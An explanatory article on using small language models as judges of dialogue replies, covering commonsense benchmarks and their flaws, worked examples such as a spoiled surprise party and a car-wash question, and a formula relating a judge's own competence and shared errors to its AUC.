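# Small language models as judges of dialogue replies: how weak commonsense affects their verdicts

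## What does a small model have to know to judge whether a reply makes sense?

A judge, or evaluator, is a language model that grades what other language models write. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to produce scores for further training, because human graders are slow and expensive. For dialogue, the judge receives the dialogue context (the turns so far) and a reply to the last turn, and returns a verdict on the reply.

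The verdict takes several forms. In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) write it as a function f(c, r) → s, which takes a context c and a reply r and returns a score s from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), along with a short explanation. Other judges answer yes or no, for instance to whether a reply is safe, or choose the better of two replies. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) calls scoring one reply pointwise and choosing between two pairwise, and adds a listwise format in which the judge ranks a set of replies. The format affects what a mistake looks like. A pairwise judge has to pick a reply even when both are nonsense, so its choice doesn't show that both are bad. It may also favour the first reply, which is why Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran every comparison in both orders.

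A judge's instructions may not mention whether a reply makes sense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DSTC12, a research competition. Its organisers had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) score whole conversations on ten qualities, including empathy and curiosity, but not on whether the replies were sensible. A judge given such a list has to notice a senseless reply unprompted and then decide which score to lower.

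### Why people use small judges

The usual judge is a large commercial model accessed over the internet. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which compares 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gives four reasons not to use one: the cost grows with every reply, the answers come back slowly, private text leaves the local network, and the provider can change the model without notice.

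Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, report cost and speed figures from PayPal, which sorts transcripts of AI coding sessions before training a model on them. With a large model as the judge, a thousand sessions cost about $6.30, and each took 1.77 seconds. The replacement, built on a 4-billion-parameter model that PayPal runs itself, costs about six cents per thousand sessions and takes under 0.2 seconds each, and the transcripts stay inside the company. A team judging dialogue replies is unlikely to save that much from a smaller model alone, since PayPal's judge computes a probability for each of a fixed set of answers in a single pass, whereas most judges generate text.

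There is no official cutoff between small and large models, but roughly 13B parameters is a practical one. The DSTC12 organisers used it when they restricted entrants to open models below that size, hoping for methods that did more than prompt the strongest system on the market. The cutoff is practical in large part because of memory. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) gives the memory needed for a 9B model's weights alone as 18 GB at 16-bit precision, or two bytes per parameter, and 9 GB at 8 bits. It lists laptop graphics cards with 6 to 24 GB.

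Current models in this range include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which *PACUTE* (2026), a study of how models handle Filipino, lists at 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini at 3.8B. Google's Gemma 4 has a 12B version and two smaller ones, E2B and E4B, which run offline on phones according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page. The E stands for "effective" parameters, a count that excludes some large lookup tables. With those tables included, the two models have about 5B and 8B parameters.

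### Judging with and without a model answer

A reference-based judge sees a correct or exemplary answer beside the reply, and a reference-free judge does not. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a correct answer turns judging into comparison, while a reference-free judge has to supply the standard itself. They also derive a formula that relates the quality of a reference-free judge's scores to its competence, meaning how often it would get the answer right on its own.

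References help weaker judges. Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models, from 7B to 72B, on pairs of answers that people had already compared. On average, the judges agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time with a standard reference-free prompt, and 79.1% with a reference from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and explicit advice on how to use it. A little of that gain comes from better wording, since the researchers' own reference-free prompt reached 73.7%. The gain over the standard prompt was smaller on MT-Bench, the set in their collection built to test conversation over several turns, where agreement rose from 74.6% to 76.7%.

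One plausible reason for the small gain is that open conversation rarely has one correct reply. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) gives an example in which one member of an engaged couple says the airline is offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package, but stops before naming the destination. Five language models wrote the partner's next line, and guessed the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. All five replies fit, so if the reference answer is Fiji, a judge would be wrong to mark down Hawaii for being different.

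Older automatic measures made this mistake constantly. They counted the words that a reply shared with a human-written one, and *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) notes that such counts match human opinion only weakly in open conversation. *MPCEval* (2026), which covers conversations among several people, criticizes reference-based measures in general on the same grounds. Good references also take human effort to collect, as *BoK* (2025) points out, and nobody has written any for a live chat with a stranger. So a dialogue judge mostly works without references and must itself have the knowledge needed to reject a bad reply.

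### Commonsense, physical and social

Much of that knowledge is commonsense. *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) defines this, following earlier work, as "practical knowledge and reasoning concerning everyday situations and events" that most people share. Because people share it, they seldom state it. In the paper's example, someone mentions having to perform in front of a thousand people tomorrow, and the listener reassures them. The listener has inferred that the speaker is nervous, though the speaker never said so. Anyone judging the reply has to make the same inference, or the reassurance looks like a change of subject.

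Physical commonsense covers objects, space, time and cause, such as knowing that a tipped cup spills or that nobody attends two meetings in different cities at noon. Social commonsense covers what other people know, want, feel and expect. The performer's nerves are a social example, as are most of the 25,000 dialogues that Zhou and colleagues collected, which grew out of prompts about everyday social events. The division is useful but rough, and ordinary replies often depend on both kinds.

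### The surprise party

Suppose A says "I'm planning a surprise party for Dana on Friday" and B replies "Great, I'll ask Dana which cake she wants for it." Most adults see immediately that B is about to ruin the surprise, but the reasoning takes about six steps to spell out.

1. "For Dana" makes Dana the guest of honour and not one of the helpers.
2. A surprise party works only if the guest of honour does not find out beforehand.
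3. So Dana does not know about the party now, and A wants to keep it that way until Friday.
4. Somebody has to choose a cake before the party starts, so B means to ask before then.
5. "It" is the party, and a person who hears the question "which cake do you want for the party?" learns that there is a party.
6. Dana will therefore know too early, and the plan that B has just called great will fail.

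Step 4 is about time. The other steps are mostly social and require keeping track of what A, B and Dana each know. Each step is easy, but a judge that misses any one of them has no reason left to object, because the reply is grammatical, stays on topic by mentioning the party, the guest and a cake, warmly offers help, and doesn't deny anything A said. A judge rating it for helpfulness and clarity could easily give it full marks.

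Whether B's reply makes sense depends on the inference, as two small edits show. The reply becomes a good one if A's turn leaves out the word "surprise", or if B asks Dana's sister instead. Because the wording hardly changes between the sound and faulty versions, a judge that responds mainly to wording and tone will probably score them alike. Counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer would do even worse. If the reference answer were "Great, I'll ask Dana's sister which cake to get", the faulty reply would share five of its ten words with it, while the sensible reply "What time should we all arrive?" would share none.

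The exchange with Dana is invented, but the same fault occurs in real data. Mendonça and colleagues read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and found that the replies were almost always fluent but sometimes made no sense, as when one spoiled a surprise party. They classify this as a commonsense fault, which they define as a lack of common knowledge and logic, and use a separate label, coherence, for replies that contradict or ignore something earlier in the dialogue. A grader could defend either label for B's reply because it ignores the word "surprise", so counts of commonsense faults depend somewhat on the grader.

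*Soda-Eval* also contains a similar error about the physical world. A customer asks a hair stylist for something completely different. The stylist proposes starting with a shorter style and adds, "We can always go longer if you change your mind." To object, a judge needs to know that cutting removes hair, that a stylist cannot put it back, and that it takes months to regrow. The reply reads as well as B's and even sounds reassuring, and it would be sound advice if "shorter" and "longer" were swapped. GPT-4, the large model that graded the collection, gave it 2 out of 5.

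### How researchers score a judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 replies, 20 of them faulty, and flags 6 of the faulty replies and 8 of the sound ones. Its recall on errors, the share of faulty replies that it flags, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Its false alarm rate, the share of sound replies that it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Accuracy would be misleading here, because this judge is right about 78 of the 100 replies, while a judge that approved every reply would be right about 80.

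Recall and false alarms need a yes-or-no verdict. When a judge gives scores instead, researchers often use AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random good reply scores higher than a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. If three good replies score 5, 4 and 3 and two bad ones score 4 and 2, the good reply scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues' version of AUC equals ½ × (1 + recall on errors − false alarm rate), so the judge in the last paragraph scores ½ × (1 + 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60. In the DSTC12 competition, the best entry reached 0.965 on safe-or-unsafe verdicts across several languages. Where safety depended on local customs and laws, the best score was 0.513, close to guessing, from a 1B model that the organisers had supplied as a baseline.

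Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, usually the judge's and people's. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank five replies and the judge swaps only the top two, the correlation is 0.9. If the judge instead moves the worst reply to the top and keeps the others in order, the correlation is 0. The same mistake among 100 replies gives 0.94, so the correlation over a large set can be high even when a few verdicts are very bad.

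Actual correlations for small judges of dialogue can be far lower. The 8B Llama 3 judge at DSTC12 had an average correlation of 0.168 with human ratings over the ten qualities, yet it beat both competing teams. That average overstates the agreement because the organisers averaged absolute values, so the judge's slightly negative correlation on skill counted as positive.

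## Which simple physical and social inferences do small models get wrong?

Small models usually get simple physical questions right but do much worse on questions about what people want, feel or will do next. The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that researchers give to many models. Benchmarks have faults that can make a small model look better or worse than it is. Their scores matter for judging because they estimate a model's competence.

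### The car wash and the balloons

A well-known physical example began as a post on Mastodon, a social network. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the poster wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered "walk". The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

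Walking, the wrong answer, seems right because the distance is only 50 metres, and for most errands a short distance is reason enough to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the error salience bias, meaning that the stated distance leads the model to treat the question as one about convenience and overlook the unstated requirement that the car has to come along. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot says the question is trickier than it sounds but still recommends walking, except for people who have trouble walking.

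*The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows how much the stated distance affects models' answers. The researchers put the car wash 100 metres away, worded the question six ways, and measured how strongly each of seven models preferred "walk" to "drive". Six models preferred walking on all six wordings. Their average preferences ranged from 2.2 in log-odds, or about nine to one, to 13.8, or about a million to one. Over this and two similar scenarios, the six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller effects that varied in direction.

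The researchers also varied the distance. Someone who understands the errand would drive whether the car wash is near or far, so a model's preference should not change with distance. In all seven models, it changed along the same S-shaped curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, but shifted towards driving. The need for the car therefore affected the preference, but only as one factor weighed against distance. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120B parameters and the only one of the seven to choose driving on all six wordings. Its curve is low enough to give the right answer at 100 metres. The error did not shrink steadily with model size, and large commercial chatbots make it too, so it is not limited to small models.

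SocialIQA, a widely used test of social commonsense, gives a very short story about people and a question with three possible answers. In an invented example, Sam is hanging balloons for Dana's surprise party and hears Dana on the stairs. What will Sam want to do next: ask Dana to hold the tape, hide the balloons, or order a pizza? The right answer is to hide the balloons. Asking Dana for help is the tempting mistake, because people hanging balloons often want a second pair of hands, and only the word "surprise" rules it out. Developers generally report only total SocialIQA scores, not which wrong answers a model chose, so it is a guess, by analogy with the car wash, that small models choose this kind of wrong answer.

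### Scores by size

The effect of size is clearest within one family, where the models share most of their design. Google's *gemma 3 270m*, the model card for the 2025 Gemma 3 family, lists results for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. In HellaSwag, it chooses among four continuations of a scene, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

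| Test | Chance | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical) | 50 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.3 | about 95 |
| SocialIQA (social) | 33.3 | – | 48.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 54.9 | about 84 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 25 | 40.9 | 62.3 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 | over 95 |
| WinoGrande (who or what is meant) | 50 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 94 |

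The human scores come from the test makers. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported over 95% for people when the best models scored below 48%. A 1B model now easily outscores those models.

The raw percentages are hard to compare because chance differs from row to row. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. The share it answers without guessing is then (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is its accuracy and c is chance. By this formula, Gemma 3 4B answers about 59% of the PIQA questions and 28% of the SocialIQA questions without guessing, compared with about 90% and 76% for people. The assumption is crude, since the car wash example shows that a model can choose a wrong option more often than it would by random guessing, but the difference between the physical and social tests is too large for that to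 matter much.

Most of the improvement comes at the smaller sizes. HellaSwag rises by 21 points from 270M to 1B and by another 15 to 4B, but by only 1.4 from 12B to 27B. PIQA rises by about six points on each of the first two steps, then by 2.2 from 4B to 12B and 1.5 from 12B to 27B. SocialIQA is nearly flat, with the 27B model scoring only six points higher than the 1B model. WinoGrande is the exception, as its largest gain (9.6 points) comes between 4B and 12B. A 4B judge could therefore be decent at household physics and still misjudge whom a pronoun refers to.

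The models compared in each row differ in training data as well as size. Google trained the 4B model on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the 12B model on 12 trillion, so the extra text may explain as much of the jump on WinoGrande as the extra parameters do. The scores in the table are also for the pretrained models, before the further training that makes them follow instructions, whereas a judge is normally an instruction-tuned model. The model card gives scores for both versions of the 270M model, and the tuned version is slightly worse on PIQA, at 66.2%.

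None of the four tests isolates the ability to keep track of what each person knows, which is the skill that matters most in the surprise party example. Psychologists test this skill with false-belief stories, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the person being tested says where the second character will look for it. SocialIQA's questions are mostly about motives, feelings and next steps, so a model's score on it is only weak evidence about whether the model would notice that Dana is about to find out.

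The table also overstates how well small models do in languages other than English. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a benchmark in 141 language varieties, built by hand by more than 350 researchers. One part has two options per question and draws heavily on local food, customs and objects. The other has 103 questions with four options, which were machine-translated and then checked by native speakers of each language. Among open models from 300M to 120B, accuracy on the first part rose steadily with size and began to level off only around 30 to 40B, a much larger size than the one at which Gemma 3's scores level off on the English PIQA. This is probably because the scores are averages over more than 130 language varieties, and knowledge of the rarer ones takes more parameters and more text. Even the best open model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on European languages but 60.5% on those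 of Sub-Saharan Africa in the four-option part.

Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, found a similar pattern when models had to write. They gave small models (1B to 9B parameters) three words and asked for a sensible sentence containing all of them. They measured how much closer the result was to a sensible sentence than to a senseless one with the same words. On most measures, the difference was larger in English than in Spanish, Dutch or Valencian. The measures may work better in English, which would exaggerate the gap between languages.

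### Newer small models and older large ones

Small models now score about as well as some much larger ones from a few years ago. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the first Gemma models, gives PIQA scores of 78.8% and 80.5% for the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. Gemma 3 4B scores 79.6%, between the two. The 2B model in the first Gemma family had already reached 77.3%. On HellaSwag, Gemma 3 4B and LLaMA-2 7B both score 77.2%, but the comparison favours Gemma because its prompt included ten worked examples and LLaMA-2's included none.

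However, newer models do not always do better on commonsense tests. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemma 3 with Gemma 2, the previous generation. The older 9B model scored 81.9% on PIQA, 53.3% on SocialIQA and 73.9% on WinoGrande. The newer 12B model scored almost the same, at 81.8%, 53.4% and 74.3%, despite having a third more parameters. The older 2B model also did about as well as the newer 4B model on SocialIQA and slightly better on WinoGrande. Mathematics did improve, with the newer 4B model scoring 38.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, against 25.0% for the older 2B. Kamath and colleagues say that commonsense was not a focus of the new version. A developer who picks a judge because it is recent or good at mathematics may get no more commonsense than an older model has.

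### Right answers without the question

A benchmark measures commonsense only if models need commonsense to answer its questions correctly. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested this for HellaSwag, which asks models to choose among four endings to a scene. When they deleted the start of the scene and left only the endings, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average. Replacing the start with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without seeing the start of the scene.

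The wrong endings are often easy to spot because an early GPT model wrote them, and its prose was much worse than the human-written text that supplied the right endings. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, review all 10,042 items in the set that developers normally use. It marked 85% as having at least one absurd wrong option, such as one about improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Wrong endings contained typos or bad grammar in 69% of items, compared with 24% for right endings. Length is another cue. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest, and 59% of the time otherwise.

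These cues inflate small models' scores and also seem to account for much of the gap between small and large models. In Chizhov and colleagues' HellaSwag results, the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 gets about 66% right with the question and 48% without it, while the 32B version gets about 84% and 62%. Removing the question therefore only reduces the larger model's lead from 18 points to 14. Much of what looks like better commonsense on HellaSwag may be a better ability to tell normal text from odd text.

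PIQA has the same problem in a milder form. Gemma 3 12B got 86.4% right with the question and 77.1% without it. On the English part of *Global PIQA*, which has only 100 questions, it got 84.6% and 79.7%. Only WinoGrande passed the check, because the model fell to chance without the sentence. Commonsense can sometimes help a model choose correctly without the question, because some household methods are absurd whatever the goal. But this is the least useful kind of commonsense for judging dialogue. B's offer to ask Dana about the cake is sensible by itself and is a mistake only because of what A said.

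### Wrong labels and memorised items

Mistakes in the answer key mostly make a model's score too low rather than too high, because the model loses the point when it chooses a good answer that the key marks wrong. The Gemini review found a better answer than the official one in 1.1% of HellaSwag items, and more than one acceptable answer in 8%. An earlier check of 300 items, cited by Chizhov and colleagues, found errors of some kind in 36%.

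Wrong labels lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose each test item has two options and a random share e of the items are labeled wrongly. A model with a true accuracy of a then scores a − e(2a − 1). If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 59%. Wrong labels therefore shrink the measured gap between a small model and a large one. They also limit how high a model can score, which may partly explain why a curve flattens at the top.

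Memorised items raise scores instead. Test questions circulate on the web, where developers get training data, so a model may repeat an answer it was trained on without making the inference. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this explains their HellaSwag result. Models kept many of their wrong answers when the researchers removed the question, and memorising the right answers would not cause that. Items that closely resembled HellaSwag's public training questions were also no more likely to show the pattern. The researchers can't rule out memorisation in models whose training data is secret. Where it happens, it probably helps large models more, because they can store more exact text, and so makes small models look weaker by comparison than they are.

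### Ranking options and answering in words

A tester can score a multiple-choice question without asking the model to answer it, by appending each option to the question and computing the probability the model assigns to that option. In *Global PIQA*, an option's score is log P(option | question) divided by the option's length in bytes, and the option with the highest score is chosen. For example, an option with a log-probability of −30 over 40 bytes scores −0.75, and one with −20 over 20 bytes scores −1.0. The first is chosen even though the model assigns it a lower total probability. Long options would nearly always lose without the division, but dividing gives them a slight advantage because text becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

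The alternative is to show the model all the options and have it name one. Chizhov and colleagues tried both methods on HellaSwag with two 32B models. Qwen 2.5's score rose from about 84% to 92% when it could compare the options, while OLMo 2's stayed at 86 or 87%. They cite earlier work in which prompting made small models look less capable than they were, and they did not try this method on models of 1 to 2B, which often fail to answer in the right format. Larger models in the small range have this trouble too. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues dropped a 9B Gemma model from their study because it kept producing something like computer code when they asked for a sentence.

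Small models tend to know more than their written answers show, but ranking answers by probability tends to overstate how much of that knowledge they can use. For a judge that writes out its verdict, the relevant score is the lower one, from written answers. PayPal's judge compares the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, which is closer to the ranking method, so it may lose less of what the model has learned.

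Neither method normally shows whether a model can reject every option. Chizhov and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B by replacing the right option with "none of the above". On questions the model had answered correctly before, it switched to "none of the above" only 5 to 8% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On PIQA, which has two options, it therefore nearly always chose the one it had previously rejected. This may be partly because "none of the above" is an odd way to complete a sentence. Still, a judge needs to be able to reject every option when it has to give low scores to two bad replies.

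### Agreement with people

Every test so far uses an answer key that depends on someone's judgement of what is correct. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, cite audits in which up to a quarter of commonsense labels changed in a second round of labelling. Their own study uses no answer key. It draws instead on 2,046 people's responses to 4,407 statements, which range from plain facts about the world to sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". About 23 people rated each statement, saying whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would.

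The researchers asked 35 models the same two questions. Ten are commercial, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the other 25 are open models with 80 million to 180 billion parameters. A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches the majority's. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score, called commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus × awareness, so a model with 80% on one and 70% on the other gets about 75%. A model that answered both questions by coin flip would get about 50%.

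Within model families, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4), or about 2.6 points per doubling. But family also mattered a lot. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model with about 11B parameters, scored 80.4%, close to GPT-4 (80.6%) and the top scorer, Mixtral-8x22B (82.3%), which has 141B parameters. LLaMA-2 did not follow the size trend. Its 7B version did better than 33.2% of the people, its 13B version better than almost none, and its 70B version better than 7.1%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect differences in training data. Trouble with the yes-or-no format may also have contributed, since the 13B version scored 46.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

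Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. A model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, did not reliably predict its score (the correlation was 0.22, which could be chance). Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so their ranking is out of date, but LMArena ratings are probably still an unreliable way to choose a model with good commonsense.

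Almost all the models in the study did better on statements about the physical world than on statements about social life, just as Gemma 3 does better on PIQA than on SocialIQA. But people also agree more about physical statements. The weak SocialIQA scores may therefore come partly from questions on which sensible people would differ, and a small model that gets such a question wrong hasn't necessarily missed an inference. This is less of a concern in the surprise party example, because hardly anyone would defend B's reply.

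### Right once and right every time

A model may also make an inference once and miss it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four. The prompts in a group test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. Each model answered every prompt six times. The measure of consistency is the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all right. A model that makes one mistake in six has an accuracy of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are all right, a chance of 33%. To pass a group, a model has to be right on four tries at each of its four prompts, 16 answers in all.

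The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of answers right on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If their mistakes fell at random, a model with about 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

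Those five are among the strongest commercial models, so their scores can't be used to estimate how a 4B judge would do. The study includes no small open models. The closest it has are models from the cheapest commercial tier, whose makers don't publish their sizes. At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 83.6% on a single try but 41.6% on the strict measure, GPT-6 Luna 74.8% and 25.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 68.7% and 18.6%. These three also made most of the errors on simple text procedures such as sorting or editing a string. In about a third of such errors across all the models, the model reached the right result and then gave a different final answer. A judge that reasons before it scores could fail in the same way.

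The percentages are weak evidence about everyday conversation. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning. The method does carry over to small judges, because a score from one try per question doesn't show how stable the model's knowledge is. Gemma 3 4B's 79.6% on PIQA could mean that it reliably answers four fifths of the items correctly, or that it would get a different four fifths right if the questions were reworded.

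## If a model cannot make an inference, can it still judge a reply that depends on it?

A model that cannot make an inference can sometimes judge a reply that depends on it, but not reliably. Most of the evidence comes from questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge that have one correct answer. Models that answer more of these questions correctly tend to be better judges of other models' answers. The connection is much weaker for individual questions, because a small judge often misjudges answers to questions it can solve and is often right about answers to questions it can't.

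### A judge that works out its own answer

Chen and colleagues use a simple theory to explain why a judge would need to know the answer. They assume that a reference-free judge works out its own answer and approves the answer it is judging only if the two match. The judge's answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence, whatever the other model answered. When the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.

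Under these assumptions, the judge approves a right answer with probability c, because it has to reach the same answer itself. It approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It makes some mistake with probability 1 − c, and that mistake is the same one with probability 1/(k − 1), so it approves a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

Written in terms of approvals, the AUC formula for yes-or-no verdicts is ½ × (1 + share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved). Filling in the two probabilities gives:

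AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

For a judge that answers yes-or-no questions (k = 2) correctly 75% of the time, the formula gives an AUC of 1/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. With two possible answers, the AUC always equals the competence. A judge that answers four-option questions (k = 4) correctly 40% of the time approves 40% of right answers and 0.6/3 = 20% of wrong ones, so its AUC is ½ × (1 + 0.4 − 0.2) = 0.6. It flags 80% of wrong answers but also 60% of right ones, because it rejects anything that differs from its own answer.

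If the judge's competence is 1/k, the same as blind guessing, ck − 1 is zero and the AUC is 0.5. When a question allows any free-text answer, two models that are both wrong will rarely give the same wrong answer, so the judge almost never approves a mistake. The AUC then approaches (1 + c)/2, and a judge with 40% competence gets 0.7 instead of 0.6.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Real models do not spread their mistakes evenly. Some wrong answers are tempting, like walking to the car wash, and a judge may fall for the same one as the model it is judging. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a quantity ρ (rho), the share of wrong answers that the judge would also have given. The formula becomes:

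AUC = (1 + c − ρ)/2

With c = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the AUC is 0.6. On four-option questions where the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, ρ would be only 0.1, and the AUC would be 0.8 with the same c.

Under the second formula, the AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than ρ, which makes competence above 1/k necessary but not sufficient. At a competence of 1/k, evenly spread mistakes make ρ equal to 1/k, and tempting wrong answers can only raise it, so the judge does no better than guessing. Above 1/k, the result depends on how often the judge shares the mistake. A judge with 40% competence on four-option questions is well above the 25% it would get by guessing, but its AUC is 0.475 if ρ is 0.45.

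Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. For a judge with 60% competence, this higher rate would raise ρ from 0.13 to 0.24 and lower the AUC from 0.73 to 0.68. The AUC could fall further, because when one model gets a question wrong, the other is more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

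Kim and colleagues also graded every model against a single judge's answers, much as Chen's imaginary judge would. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Small judges usually score the replies of larger models, so if they judge by comparing answers, they are more likely to underrate those replies than to overrate them.

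Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open models (1.7B to 405B parameters) on true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families.

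If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of r between their errors adds r × 0.2 × 0.8, so the total is 9.8% at r = 0.36 and 8.2% at r = 0.26. Halving each model's error rate would reduce these shared errors much more than choosing a less similar model.

A judge can also pick up a mistake from the answer it is reading, so we can't assume it works independently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, reports that even when judges were told to solve a problem themselves before grading, in many cases they made exactly the same mistake as the answer they were grading.

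### Tests on judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues checked their theory on answers from Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model made by Anthropic. The questions were research-level mathematics with five options, factual questions with free-text answers, and graduate-level science questions with four options from GPQA-Diamond. The judges, which included three small open models, also answered the questions themselves. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong, so a judge's competence could fall below the level of guessing. The table compares the AUC that the first formula gives for each judge's competence with the observed AUC.

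| Questions | Judge | Competence | Guessing | AUC from formula | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-8B | 14% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-7B | 21% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | MiMo-7B | 11% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Factual | DeepSeek-8B | 35% | near 0% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Factual | Qwen-7B | 33% | near 0% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Factual | MiMo-7B | 42% | near 0% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
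| GPQA | DeepSeek-8B | 37% | 25% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPQA | Qwen-7B | 26% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPQA | MiMo-7B | 42% | 25% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The small judges generally did better on questions they could answer themselves. None was much use on mathematics, where none could solve more than about a fifth of the problems, and Qwen-7B usually scored wrong answers above right ones. All three judged answers to factual questions better. But being able to answer the questions was not enough. MiMo-7B answered 42% of both the factual and the GPQA questions correctly, yet its AUC was 0.67 on the factual set and 0.47 on GPQA. A judge often makes the same mistake as the model it is judging when both choose from four options, as on GPQA, but rarely does when the answers are free text.

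The individual numbers fit less well. The formula should give an upper limit, since shared mistakes and random noise in the scores both make a judge worse, but four of the nine observed values are above it. The most likely reason, at least for the factual questions, is that some questions are hard for every model. A judge can give low scores to all answers to a hard question without checking any of them, and will usually be right, because most of those answers are wrong. This raises its AUC even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

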